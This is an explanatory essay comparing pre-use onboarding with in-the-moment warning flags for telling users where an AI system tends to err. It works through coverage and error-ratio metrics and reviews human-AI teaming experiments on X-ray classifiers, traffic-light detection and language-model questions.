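# Warning users about an AI's known errors: teaching before use compared with flags at the moment of decision

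## What failure regions, onboarding and flags are

AI systems tend to make more errors on some kinds of cases than on others. A developer who tests a system on enough cases will usually find some of these error-prone kinds, and must then decide how to tell users about them. The developer can teach users about them before they start work, have the software show a warning whenever such a case comes up, or do both.

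Suppose a clinician reads chest X-rays with the help of an image classifier, a program that estimates from an image whether a disease is present. The classifier does well overall but poorly on blurred images, and its developer knows this. If the hospital teaches her, she spends perhaps half an hour before her first shift learning what the classifier does well and badly. She tries some blurred images herself and sees where the classifier went wrong on them. When a blurred image arrives three weeks later, nothing on the screen reminds her of the lesson. If the hospital uses warnings instead, she gets no lesson. The software measures the blur in each image and shows a warning beside the classifier's answer if the image is blurred, saying that the classifier errs more often on images like this, while on sharp images she sees only the answer.

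A *failure region* is a describable group of cases on which an AI errs clearly more often than it does overall. Blurred images are a failure region of this classifier. *Onboarding* teaches users, before they use an AI, what it does well and where it errs. A *flag* is a warning that appears with a case because the case matches a known failure region. An *unflagged case* appears without a warning, but the AI may still be wrong on it. *Reliance* means using the AI's answer, and *overreliance* means using it when it is wrong. A user *heeds* a flag when she handles the case differently because of it, for instance by reading the image herself before she looks at the classifier's answer.

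Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built working versions of both approaches. In one task, people used an object detector to help them judge whether a road image contained a traffic light. The researchers had blurred the images to make the task hard for people. Onboarding began with a few practice images that the user judged on her own. She then saw a card that gave the detector's overall accuracy (78%, against 72% for people alone) and its accuracy on subgroups, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 90% on images with more than five. A series of lessons followed, one per region. In each, the user judged an image, learned whether she and the detector had been right, and then read a description of the region the image came from, with figures for human and AI performance and a gallery of further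 examples. Lessons she got wrong were repeated. During the work itself, a dashboard could check whether a new image fell inside one of the regions and, if so, display the region's description and a recommendation. These recommendations are somewhat broader than flags, since some advise the user to accept the AI's answer.

### Coverage and error ratio

Not every weakness is worth a user's attention. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two numbers for deciding which ones are. Let W be the set of test cases that the AI got wrong, C the set that it got right, and G the set of cases in the region. Vertical bars count the cases in a set, and ∩ picks out the cases that two sets share. Then:

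coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall inside the region. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the region divided by the number of right answers there. The more familiar error rate divides by all the cases in the region, so an error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer in three, and an error ratio of 1 means one in two. On the traffic-light task, the images with one to four lights have an error ratio of about 0.61, since the detector gets 38 wrong for every 62 it gets right.

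A useful region covers many of the AI's errors and has a high failure rate, but improving one of these tends to worsen the other. A very broad description covers many errors but also a great many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as an example of a group so broad that a user could do little with it. A very narrow description can pick out cases where the AI nearly always fails, yet account for so few errors that it is hardly worth learning.

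The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, but they note that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. They also note that a highly accurate model may have no region above a high threshold. They recommend setting the threshold with the people affected or reporting results for a range of thresholds.

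A fixed threshold can also produce failure regions too broad to be useful. In their data, GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Knowing that the model is bad at mathematics might help someone who uses it for many purposes, but it doesn't tell someone who uses it only for mathematics which answers to check. A failure region therefore needs an error rate that is both high and clearly above the AI's overall rate on the work at hand.

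### How developers find failure regions

The simplest method is to group test cases by their existing labels and count the errors in each group. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, suits this method because each problem belongs to one of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The label also supplies the description that users will read. But grouping can only find failures linked to properties that somebody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that clinical logs omit many of the signal-level image properties that degrade a classifier's performance. For example, the clinician's developer cannot use this method to find errors linked to blur if nobody logs blur.

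In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers who worked on AI products, and found that few searched for failures before release. Several released a first version quickly and learned of its failures from user feedback and error logs. Ten interviews from 2023 are thin evidence about current practice, but they suggest that a "known" error is often one that some users have already run into.

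Where labels are missing, developers can cluster embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a case, computed so that similar cases lie close together. IntegrAI, the algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues, searches the embeddings for regions, each with a centre and a radius, in which people ought to change how they use the AI. It accepts a region only if it is neither too small nor too large, the same advice holds for most cases in it, and following that advice would reduce errors by a set amount. A language model then summarises the region from 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The algorithm looks for counterexamples, meaning cases outside the region that fit the summary and cases inside that do not, and the model writes a new summary with these added to its input. For one group of road images, the first summary described highways at night in various weather. The counterexamples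 included a busy city street, and after two more rounds the summary specified a clear and uncongested highway. The captions had never stated that the road was clear, because they mentioned cars only when cars were present.

Clustering has two known problems. Zhang et al. (2025) object in *GH-ESD* that the groups are regions of a mathematical space and often match no concept a person would recognize. The chest X-ray paper points out that developers train deep networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis. Blur is plausibly variation of this kind, so the embeddings may contain little information about it, even though it causes the errors.

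A third method asks a language model to read the failures, without clustering them, and describe what they have in common. Some versions show the model only failures, while others add successes for contrast. *EvalTree* (2025) reproduces a prompt that asks for exactly 20 weaknesses, and a model given this prompt will presumably list 20 regardless of how many exist.

Stringham and colleagues tested how well such methods work. They took label groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as the known patterns, hid the labels, and used four methods to generate descriptions. "Direct" prompts GPT-4o to describe the properties the failures share. "D5" contrasts failures with successes. IntegrAI and "Mapper graphs" cluster embeddings, and a language model then describes the clusters. Another model, o3-mini, rated how closely the best generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match)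 to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings differed from a human judge's by 0.051 points on average. The table shows some of the results, all from versions of the methods that were not given the model's reasoning.

| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
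| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | no result | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting did best overall, with scores that the researchers describe as close to 4. IntegrAI scored no higher than 3.25 in any setting. The gap matters because, on the researchers' reading of the descriptions, a 4 generally has enough detail to teach from, a 3 often omits something essential and can mislead, and a 2 is useless. For example, one known pattern was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description of fractions and whole numbers mixed in multiplication or division scored 4, while one of complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", scored 2. The second description would make a user wary of the wrong problems.

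These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. The researchers had D5 and IntegrAI return exactly as many patterns as existed, a number a developer would not know. The measure also counts only the best match for each known pattern, so it does not penalize a method for describing regions that do not exist. Mozannar and colleagues also got weak results when they planted regions in simulated data and tried to recover them. IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the planted grouping and 1 is perfect agreement.

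*CB-SLICE* (2026) reports a method that found error groups in image classifiers more accurately than earlier methods on nearly every benchmark, by up to about 65 percentage points over one of them. The method works only for classifiers that reach their answers through named concepts, and the researchers again tested it on groups they already knew about.

### How many errors the regions hold

An AI's errors may be too scattered to describe, however good the search. On MathCAMPS, Stringham and colleagues found one region above their threshold for GPT-4o, with 11.2% of its errors, and five for GPT-3.5-turbo, with 37.6%. They left out one standard on which accuracy was zero, because its error ratio would have swamped the rest, so these figures may be a little low. A user who learned all of a model's regions would be forewarned of that share of its errors.

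Both models predate 2025, so their figures are best treated as historical. Studies from 2026 again examine how concentrated errors are, though each measures something slightly different.

In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) studied five open models of modest size on four tasks, including writing TypeScript code and summarizing dialogues without leaking names. They had a larger model use a sample of each model's invalid outputs to write filters, short programs that each detect one typical mistake. The top three filters caught from 0% to 75.5% of the invalid outputs, depending on the model and the task. The full sets caught from 4% to 99.3%, but some were long. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 132 filters for TypeScript, too many for a user to memorize, though software can apply them. Filters also transferred unevenly between models. On code for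 one specialized compiler, they caught 69.4% of the invalid outputs of the model they were based on but 24.4% of other models', which suggests that a developer who changes the model may have to make a new list.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to generate questions that language models get wrong, then grouped the failures with a clustering program. Between 31.7% (Grok-4.1-fast) and 50.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the failures belonged to no cluster. Errors in ordinary use may well be more scattered, because the search is designed to produce variants of failures it has already found.

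*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 7,049 wrong answers by 83 models into 17 kinds of mistake and reports a much higher coverage, 95.2%. But "coverage" has a different meaning there, because the categories, such as a computation error or a missing required element, describe what went wrong in the answer. A user who knows that a model tends to leave out required elements can learn to check for them, but she can't tell from a question whether the model will leave one out this time. Flags and onboarding about regions depend on recognizing the danger from the case itself.

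None of these studies reports coverage, as Stringham and colleagues use the term, for a frontier model of 2026, and there seems to be no published figure. For a task with good labels, a reasonable working assumption is that coverage is somewhere between 10% and 40%, but the assumption is weak because it comes from two superseded models and a single set of school problems.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Its developer has found one failure region of 100 cases, and the AI gets 20 of those wrong.

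| | AI wrong | AI right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Outside the region | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| All cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 20 out of 50, or 40%, well above the 11.2% for GPT-4o. The error ratio is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Yet the AI errs on one case in five inside the region and one in thirty outside it, a sixfold difference that most clinicians would want to know about.

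Two limits follow from the table. First, however well teaching or flagging works, knowing about this region can help with at most 20 of the 50 errors, because the other 30 are in cases where the user has no warning. Second, flag precision, the share of flagged cases on which the AI is wrong, is 20%. The AI is right on the other 80%, so a user who becomes suspicious of the whole region can do harm. Let c be the share of the AI's wrong answers in the region that a warned user corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. She then corrects 20c answers and spoils 80s. The warning helps on balance only if s is smaller than 0.25 × c, where 0.25 is the error ratio (20 wrong answers to 80 right ones). If she corrects 60% of the AI's errors in the region, she gains nothing once she also overturns 15% of its correct answers. The lower the error ratio, the better she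 must be at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones for the warning to help.

### What each approach needs from the user and the system

Teaching works only if the user remembers the region, recognizes that the case before her belongs to it, and then corrects the AI's answer. Stringham and colleagues, whose teaching study is discussed in the next section, concluded that the second step, matching cases to descriptions, is "nontrivial".

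A flag replaces the first two steps. The system must match the case to the region, and the user must heed the flag. She must still correct the answer, and a flag gives her no more skill at this than a lesson does. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to guide people who see that they should not use the AI but cannot do the task without it.

The chance that a chain works is the product of the chances that its links hold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three links holds four times in five. Either approach then corrects about 10 of the 20 errors in the region (20 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), out of 50 errors overall. Both chains end in the same step, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether people remember and recognize regions more reliably than systems match cases and users heed flags.

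Whether a flag or a lesson suits a region better can depend partly on how the developer found the region. IntegrAI gives each region both a mathematical rule for membership and a description in words. A flag can use the rule even when the description is poor, but a lesson depends on the description. Direct prompting yields only a description, so a flag needs another program, perhaps another language model, to decide which cases fit it. The choice also depends on who can recognize the cases. Software can measure blur more reliably than a tired clinician, but only the clinician can recognize patients with an unusual history that she knows and the system does not.

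A developer can teach users about the AI's errors before use, flag likely errors at the moment of decision, or do both. The argument for teaching is that a user who understands where the AI errs can apply this anywhere, without further help from the interface. The argument for flagging is that people forget, and a warning is most useful when they are making the decision. If a developer does both, the lesson explains what the flags mean, and the flags make up for what the user forgets. In the invented example, if the two approaches failed independently, at least one would alert the user to 87% of the errors in the region, and she would correct about 14 of the 20. Independence is a strong assumption, since a user who has come to expect flags may stop trying to recognize cases herself. A user who sees too many flags may also develop *alert fatigue*, which means heeding warnings less because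 they are numerous, repeated or false.

A single measurement straight after teaching, or in the first hour with a new warning, cannot show how either affects users over time. A *delayed test* measures users days or months after the teaching, with no further teaching in between, to see whether the lesson has lasted. A *withdrawal test* removes the flags that users have worked with to see whether they can still find errors for themselves.

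## The case for teaching users before they start

Software can flag only the cases it recognizes, but a clinician may know that a patient lost part of a lung to surgery years ago. If she has learned that the classifier errs on unusual anatomy, she can apply that lesson here without a flag. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) argues for onboarding on the grounds that an expert often has information the AI lacks and has to learn for herself what it implies about the AI's reliability and her own. Since she makes the final decision on every case, she may also catch errors that nobody foresaw.

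Teaching also doesn't interrupt people's work. In Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light study, people who had only taken the lessons averaged 5.9 seconds per image, while people who had taken the lessons and also saw recommendations on the dashboard averaged 7.6 seconds. The extra 1.7 seconds per image adds up for someone who reads images all day.

Teaching users before they start may also help them keep the habit of judging the AI's answers themselves. Without warnings at the moment of decision, they have to ask in every case whether the AI is likely to be right, and regular practice may maintain that skill, while users who get warnings can leave the question to the interface. This is plausible, but the teaching studies below all ended within a single session or soon after it, so they can't show whether the habit lasts for months.

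The whole argument holds only if users can apply a rule learned from examples to new cases and can tell where the rule stops applying. The experiments suggest that many people find this hard.

### How the lessons work

Before the traffic-light lessons, users read a card that listed the detector's accuracy figures, its input, its output (a prediction, a box around any light it found and a confidence score), its training objective and the source of its training images, which came from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. A user who knows where the images came from can guess that the detector might do worse on roads elsewhere, although no region in the lessons covers this.

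Mozannar and colleagues modelled the card partly on 2019 work by Cai and colleagues, who studied 21 pathologists to find out what clinicians want to know about an AI before they work with it. Such a study can help a developer decide what to put on a card, but it can't show that clinicians who read the card make better decisions.

The card also had weaknesses. The researchers listed subgroups whose accuracy differed from the detector's average with a p-value of 0.05 or less. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they concede that many of the differences might not be significant after a correction. Some differences were also too small to be of much use. The detector was right on 75% of images in daytime or overcast weather and on 76% of images with few pedestrians, against 78% overall. The worst subgroup, images with one to four traffic lights, is hard to use because a user trying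 to find out whether an image contains a light doesn't yet know how many it contains. She has to work out for herself that the detector often misses lights when there are only a few, so she should look again when it reports none.

The lessons came next, ten for the traffic-light task and seven for a second task with multiple-choice questions. In each lesson, users attempted a case, got feedback, and then saw the region's description and gallery. They repeated the lessons they got wrong. A program picked each case at random from those in the region for which the region's advice was correct. Users could see the AI's answer and press a button to adopt it. They answered before they knew anything about the region, so they could discover that their usual way of using the AI failed there. The interface recommended using or ignoring the AI on cases of this kind only after they answered. The researchers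 emphasized examples because of a theory from cognitive science that people decide about a new case by recalling similar ones.

This kind of onboarding includes warnings, but several lessons also recommend using the AI. People who had taken the traffic-light lessons pressed the button to adopt the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people who had only read the card.

It isn't clear how much the descriptions contributed. The traffic-light lessons described one region as city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather, and another as city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signage. Few users could say which of these an image belonged to. The multiple-choice task had much clearer descriptions, such as questions about psychology and neuroscience. Yet the lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights but not on the multiple-choice questions.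 The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the attempts, the feedback and the galleries may have taught people more than the descriptions did.

### When users work out the rule themselves

The 2022 exemplar study used an earlier version of these lessons and started from a formal model of the learner. Let z be a new case, let zᵢ be the i-th example from the lessons, and let K(z, zᵢ) measure how similar the two are. The user applies the lesson of example i if the similarity exceeds a threshold γᵢ. The lessons that bear on z are then:

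B(z) = { i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ }

If B(z) contains any lessons, the user follows the majority of them, giving more weight to more similar examples. If it is empty, she does what she did before the teaching. The threshold is the hard part, because she sets it herself and nobody else can observe it. If she sets it too high, she applies the lesson only to near copies of the example, and if she sets it too low, she applies it to cases where it is false.

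Mozannar and colleagues used this model to choose the examples. Their algorithm adds one at a time, always the one that would remove the most errors. Write L for the user's expected loss, which here can simply be her number of errors. The researchers proved that

L(chosen examples) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best possible examples) + (1/e) × L(no examples)

where 1/e is about 0.37. Suppose an untaught user would make 100 errors and the best possible set of examples would bring this down to 40. The algorithm's set then leaves her with at most about 62. The guarantee holds only if all cases within an example's range call for the same action, and only for a user who learns as the model assumes.

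In simulations, the method worked better when the algorithm had more information about the user. The benchmark was an ideal rule that assigns each case to the person or the AI, whichever is less likely to err on it. After 30 examples, a simulated user was 6.4 percentage points below this benchmark if the algorithm had full information about her, and 13.5 points below if it lacked information about which cases she got wrong. When it had no information about her and her thresholds were also noisy, the gap was 15.1 points, only slightly better than the 16.7 points for a user without lessons. To choose good lessons, developers therefore need data on users' own errors as well as the AI's.

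The researchers then tried teaching real people, randomly assigning 150 crowd workers to three groups of 50. Workers were given questions about a short passage with a helpful sentence removed, and could answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. The AI was simulated, and was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics. The researchers had first analysed one of the best real models for this task, but its error regions were few and small.

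Workers in the main group completed nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw two contrasting examples and ten words typical of the region. They then wrote down the lesson in their own words. During the 15-question test, their written lessons stayed on the screen so they didn't have to remember them. The AI's answer was hidden, so they had to judge from the question alone whether the AI would be right.

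Of the 50 people in the group, 25 wrote accurate lessons, naming the right topic and whether the AI was good or bad at it. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as that the AI is good at questions about people when the region was about musicians. The other 11 wrote lessons that the researchers could not understand. The design of the teaching evidently matters a good deal, because only 14 of 50 people wrote accurate lessons in a second group, which studied examples picked by another method and saw no contrasting cases.

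People who wrote accurate lessons also did better on the test, scoring 62.8 on F1 against 53.5 for the others in their group. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. But nobody was assigned to write accurate lessons, and careful workers probably write better lessons and also read passages more carefully, which weakens this as evidence for teaching. Between randomly assigned groups, there was little difference. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, and a third group without lessons scored 57.6. However, the third group could see the AI's answers during the test, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to teaching.

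Even people who knew the rule often failed to act on it. People given accurate lessons scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI. The AI alone scored 46.7 on the whole test, so they chose topics it was good at only slightly more often than chance. If they had followed a correct rule for every topic, they would have scored close to 100 on these questions. Nine lessons could cover at most nine of the 11 topics, which explains some of the shortfall. Handing a question over also saved people from reading the passage, which may explain more of it. They were better at recognizing which questions to answer themselves, and scored 73.9 on those.

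### Predicting where a model will fail

The 2023 lessons supplied descriptions of the regions because half of the workers had failed to describe them. But a user still has to decide which description fits the case in front of her. Stringham and colleagues examined this step in a study published in December 2025. They reused questions and descriptions from the 2023 work, so the model was GPT-3.5-turbo. The list of subjects it was bad at is outdated, but how people learn such a list should not depend much on the model.

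Twenty participants each read 20 multiple-choice questions. Without answering them, they said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it or were uncertain, and gave a reason. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same questions again in a random order. Eighteen participants improved at anticipating the model's failures. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, gave a p-value of 0.0009. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it (0.20 against 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some participants still scored as low as 0.25 after the lesson.

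A result this strong from 20 people deserves attention, but the study's design leaves several other explanations open. Everyone took the lesson, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just from seeing the same questions twice. The second test came in the same session, which took at most an hour and a quarter, so the study didn't measure how much people forget over time. The participants were doctoral students in natural language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' personal network. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but in a pilot with six of them, they got nonsensical reasons and misread instructions. After rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. Ordinary users of an AI product may be more like the crowd workers than the participants.

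Much of the participants' improvement may have come from learning to recognize when no lesson applies, which is useful but different from knowing where the model fails. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response to these seems to have been "uncertain". The score on them rose from 0.00 to 0.63. If they count as a quarter of the overall score, they add about 0.16 to it (0.63 × 5/20), compared with an average gain that must lie between 0.11 and 0.20.

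Results varied widely by subject, with scores rising in nine, staying the same in one and falling in four. The table shows a selection of subjects. Each figure is the share of responses that correctly predicted how the model would do.

| Subject of the question | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
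| Public relations | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Stringham and colleagues trace the pattern to the wording of the lessons. The lessons explicitly mentioned every subject that improved except business ethics. They mentioned none of the four that got worse, but participants seem to have matched these to descriptions of other things. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and participants apparently took this to include questions about moral scenarios. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards, although the model was bad at them. With machine learning and statistics, participants made the opposite mistake. They had learned that the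 model does badly on questions with quantitative calculations, and they now distrusted it on questions it could answer. The score for computer science, which nothing in the lessons resembled, did not change.

These mistakes weigh against the main argument for teaching, which is that a taught user can extend a rule to cases no detector would match. People here extended rules readily, but often to the wrong cases. The error is understandable, since a statistics question does involve calculation. On moral scenarios, the lesson made people more inclined to overrely on the model. In the formal model's terms, they set their thresholds too low, and because the description had no boundary, they had little reason to set them higher.

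A better lesson might state the boundary. For example, the sociology lesson could include a question about a moral scenario and say that the model does badly on those. The contrasting examples in the 2022 study were an attempt at this. One lesson on its sample screens says that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography. However, such boundaries protect only against confusions the developer has anticipated, and each boundary gives the user more to learn.

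### Why a correct prediction may not lead to a better decision

Mozannar and colleagues found no gain in accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from their lessons. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure. A user may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question, or may use the model's answer anyway because her own guess would be worse.

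The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a user can only accept the AI's answer or replace it with her own, and let h be the share of cases in the region that she gets right alone. In a region with error ratio e, the AI gets 1/(1 + e) of the cases right. She gains by ignoring it throughout the region only if

h > 1/(1 + e)

At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right two times in three. In the 2023 study, people working alone got about 53% of the multiple-choice questions right. A user who does no better than that inside the region loses about 14 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the AI there, even if she has learned the region perfectly. She gains only if the error ratio exceeds about 0.89. On the traffic-light images, people were nearly as accurate as the detector, so they had more to gain from knowing where it failed.

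So a lesson can succeed completely and still leave accuracy unchanged. But this doesn't show that the 2023 lessons succeeded. Stringham and colleagues used a different measure and recruited their own acquaintances instead of crowd workers. Their participants never answered the questions, so nobody knows whether their accuracy would have risen. A fair comparison of the two measures would require a study that records both for the same people.

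Which measure matters more depends on what the user can do once she distrusts the AI. The participants in these experiments had nobody to ask, but a clinician who expects the classifier to be wrong can order another image or ask a colleague to read this one. Correctly predicting the error is then useful even if she could not have made the diagnosis alone. None of the three experiments taught professionals about a tool they use in their work, so they did not test this advantage.

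Finally, a lesson is about a particular version of an AI. Mozannar and colleagues treat the AI as fixed, and note that users have to update their picture of it whenever it changes. A developer who replaces a model can replace its list of flags on the same day, but has to teach every user again. A user who misses the new lesson may keep distrusting the model where it has improved and trusting it where it has become worse.

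## The case for flagging cases as they arise

With flags, users don't have to remember lessons or work out which one applies to the case in front of them. In Stringham and colleagues' study, participants often matched questions to the wrong lesson within about an hour of learning the lessons. Software applies the same boundary every time and can handle far more regions than a person could learn.

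A flag also has the advantage of timing, because the clinician sees it while she can still act on it. A lesson helps only if something makes her think of it, and a user who already trusts the AI has little reason to. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who trusted a model's predictions unconditionally, although its developers knew that some were wrong. The interface included a gallery of similar patients that showed how the model worked, but users outside the development team ignored it. Marai and colleagues conclude that information about an AI's limits has to appear without the user asking for it. They base this on their own experience rather than an experiment, but a user who sees no reason to doubt the AI is indeed unlikely to look for one.

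Even after long training, users can be misled by an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some physicians got error-free suggestions, while others got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it does show that bad advice can still mislead trained physicians when nothing marks it as doubtful.

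A model's failures are often hard to fix. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites interviews in which developers reported that fixing one problem often made the model fail somewhere else. New training data can also be expensive or hard to find. Until the developer fixes the failures, flags let people work with the imperfect model, and the developer can test each new version and update the flags to match.

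### How software matches a case to a region

A region such as blurred X-rays needs only a measurement and a cutoff. Regions that come from clustering need a more general method. In IntegrAI, the algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues, each region has a centre c, a radius γ and a list of weights w. The software computes the embedding of the new case and appends the AI's output, which gives a list of numbers x. The case belongs to the region if

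‖w ∘ (x − c)‖ < γ

The sign ∘ means that the software multiplies each difference between x and c by its own weight, and the double bars stand for the length of the result. Written out for d numbers, the condition is

√[ (w₁(x₁ − c₁))² + … + (w_d(x_d − c_d))² ] < γ

An invented case with three numbers shows how the rule works, though real embeddings contain hundreds. Let x = (0.9, 0.2, 1), where the last number is 1 because the detector found no traffic light. The region has centre (0.6, 0.6, 1), weights (2, 0.5, 1) and radius 0.7. The weighted differences are 0.6, −0.2 and 0, so the distance is √0.40, or about 0.63, and the case is inside the region. If the detector had found a light, the last number would be 0, the distance would rise to about 1.18, and the same image would fall outside. A region can therefore be limited to one kind of answer, which helps if the detector tends to miss lights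 but seldom reports one that isn't there.

If a case lies in several regions, IntegrAI takes a majority vote among their recommendations. It makes no recommendation for a case that lies in none. The advice can be wrong even when cases are matched perfectly. In one set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues required only that 80% of the cases in a region call for the same action. They also calculated that a team following the recommendations from ten regions would err on 17.8% of new traffic-light images. The detector alone errs on about 22%, going by the accuracy on the users' card. The gain is modest, and it assumes that users follow the advice.

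The radius determines how many cases are flagged. In the earlier worked example, the region held 100 cases, 20 of them errors. Suppose the developer widens it to add another 100 cases, six of them errors. Coverage rises from 40% to 52%, but flag precision falls from 20% to 13%, and the error ratio from 0.25 to about 0.15. A user who corrects 60% of the errors can now overturn only about 9% of the AI's right answers in the region, down from 15%, before doing more harm than good to overall accuracy. Widening the radius makes sense if a missed error is much worse than a needless second look, as it may be in medicine.

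### How a flag differs from a confidence score

Many AI systems already show a confidence score, the system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A flag about a failure region is based instead on how often the developer has seen the AI err on similar cases, so it can warn the user about likely errors even when the confidence score is high. In the worked example, the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, so a score of 95% on every case would be accurate on average. But inside the region the AI is right only 80% of the time, so the same score would be too high there.

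Confidence scores can vary from case to case within a region, whereas a flag puts the same warning on the 20 wrong answers and the 80 right ones. If the scores tend to be lower when the AI is wrong, showing both would help the user decide which flagged cases to examine closely. Confidence scores can also be shown without first finding a region, so they may help with the scattered errors that no flag covers.

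### What a flag can trigger

The simplest flag is a notice that the AI is less reliable on this kind of case. It takes little time to read, but the user has to guess how much less reliable the AI is and what to do about it. Stating the AI's accuracy is more useful, since someone who gets 75% of such cases right should treat an AI with 20% accuracy differently from one with 70%. The flag can also describe the likely mistake, such as that the AI often confuses two particular species.

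A stronger flag withholds the AI's answer until the user has given her own, so that she looks at the case before the answer can sway her. If the two answers differ, she knows to look at the case again, and otherwise she can usually move on. This adds time to every flagged case, including the many on which the AI is right.

The interface can also hide the AI's answer. This prevents overreliance in the region, but it helps only users who would do better there alone. At an error ratio of 0.25, they would have to get more than 80% of the cases right. Mozannar and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which the system chose when to show or hide the AI's prediction, based on estimates of how likely the AI and the user were to be right. Showing users both estimates improved their performance. Another method they describe changes the AI's displayed confidence to push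 users towards or away from its answer. They object that this misleads users about what the AI can do. A user who discovered it would also have good reason to distrust later warnings.

### Flags that state the AI's accuracy

Cabrera and colleagues tested flags on 225 crowd workers, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sort satellite images into ten classes, or identify ten species of bird. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to work alone, 25 with an AI, and 25 with the same AI plus flags. They told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate. They later excluded 16 people who had failed an attention check or scored below 10%.

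Each person labelled 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten came from two groups of five, and the AI was right on two in one group and one in the other.

| Task | Group with 40% accuracy | Group with 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
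| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

In the flag condition, a message appeared on these ten cases. For reviews, it gave the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. For images, it gave the percentage of the time the AI confused the two classes.

The setup was very favourable to flags. The researchers simulated the AI and chose which answers it would get wrong, so seven of its eight errors fell inside the regions, a coverage of 88%, compared with 37.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo on school mathematics. Flag precision was 70%. Matching was also perfect because the researchers picked the images by their true labels. A real system wouldn't have a label showing that a bird is a woodpecker, but it could show the flag whenever the AI answers with one of the two woodpecker names.

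On reviews, people with the AI and flags were more accurate overall than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On birds, they were more accurate by 0 to 16 points. On satellite images, the three conditions did not differ significantly. The comparison with people working alone mixes the effect of the flags with the effect of the AI, and some of the gain came from unflagged cases, on which the AI was nearly always right. People with flags were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without flags in any task, but with about 25 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

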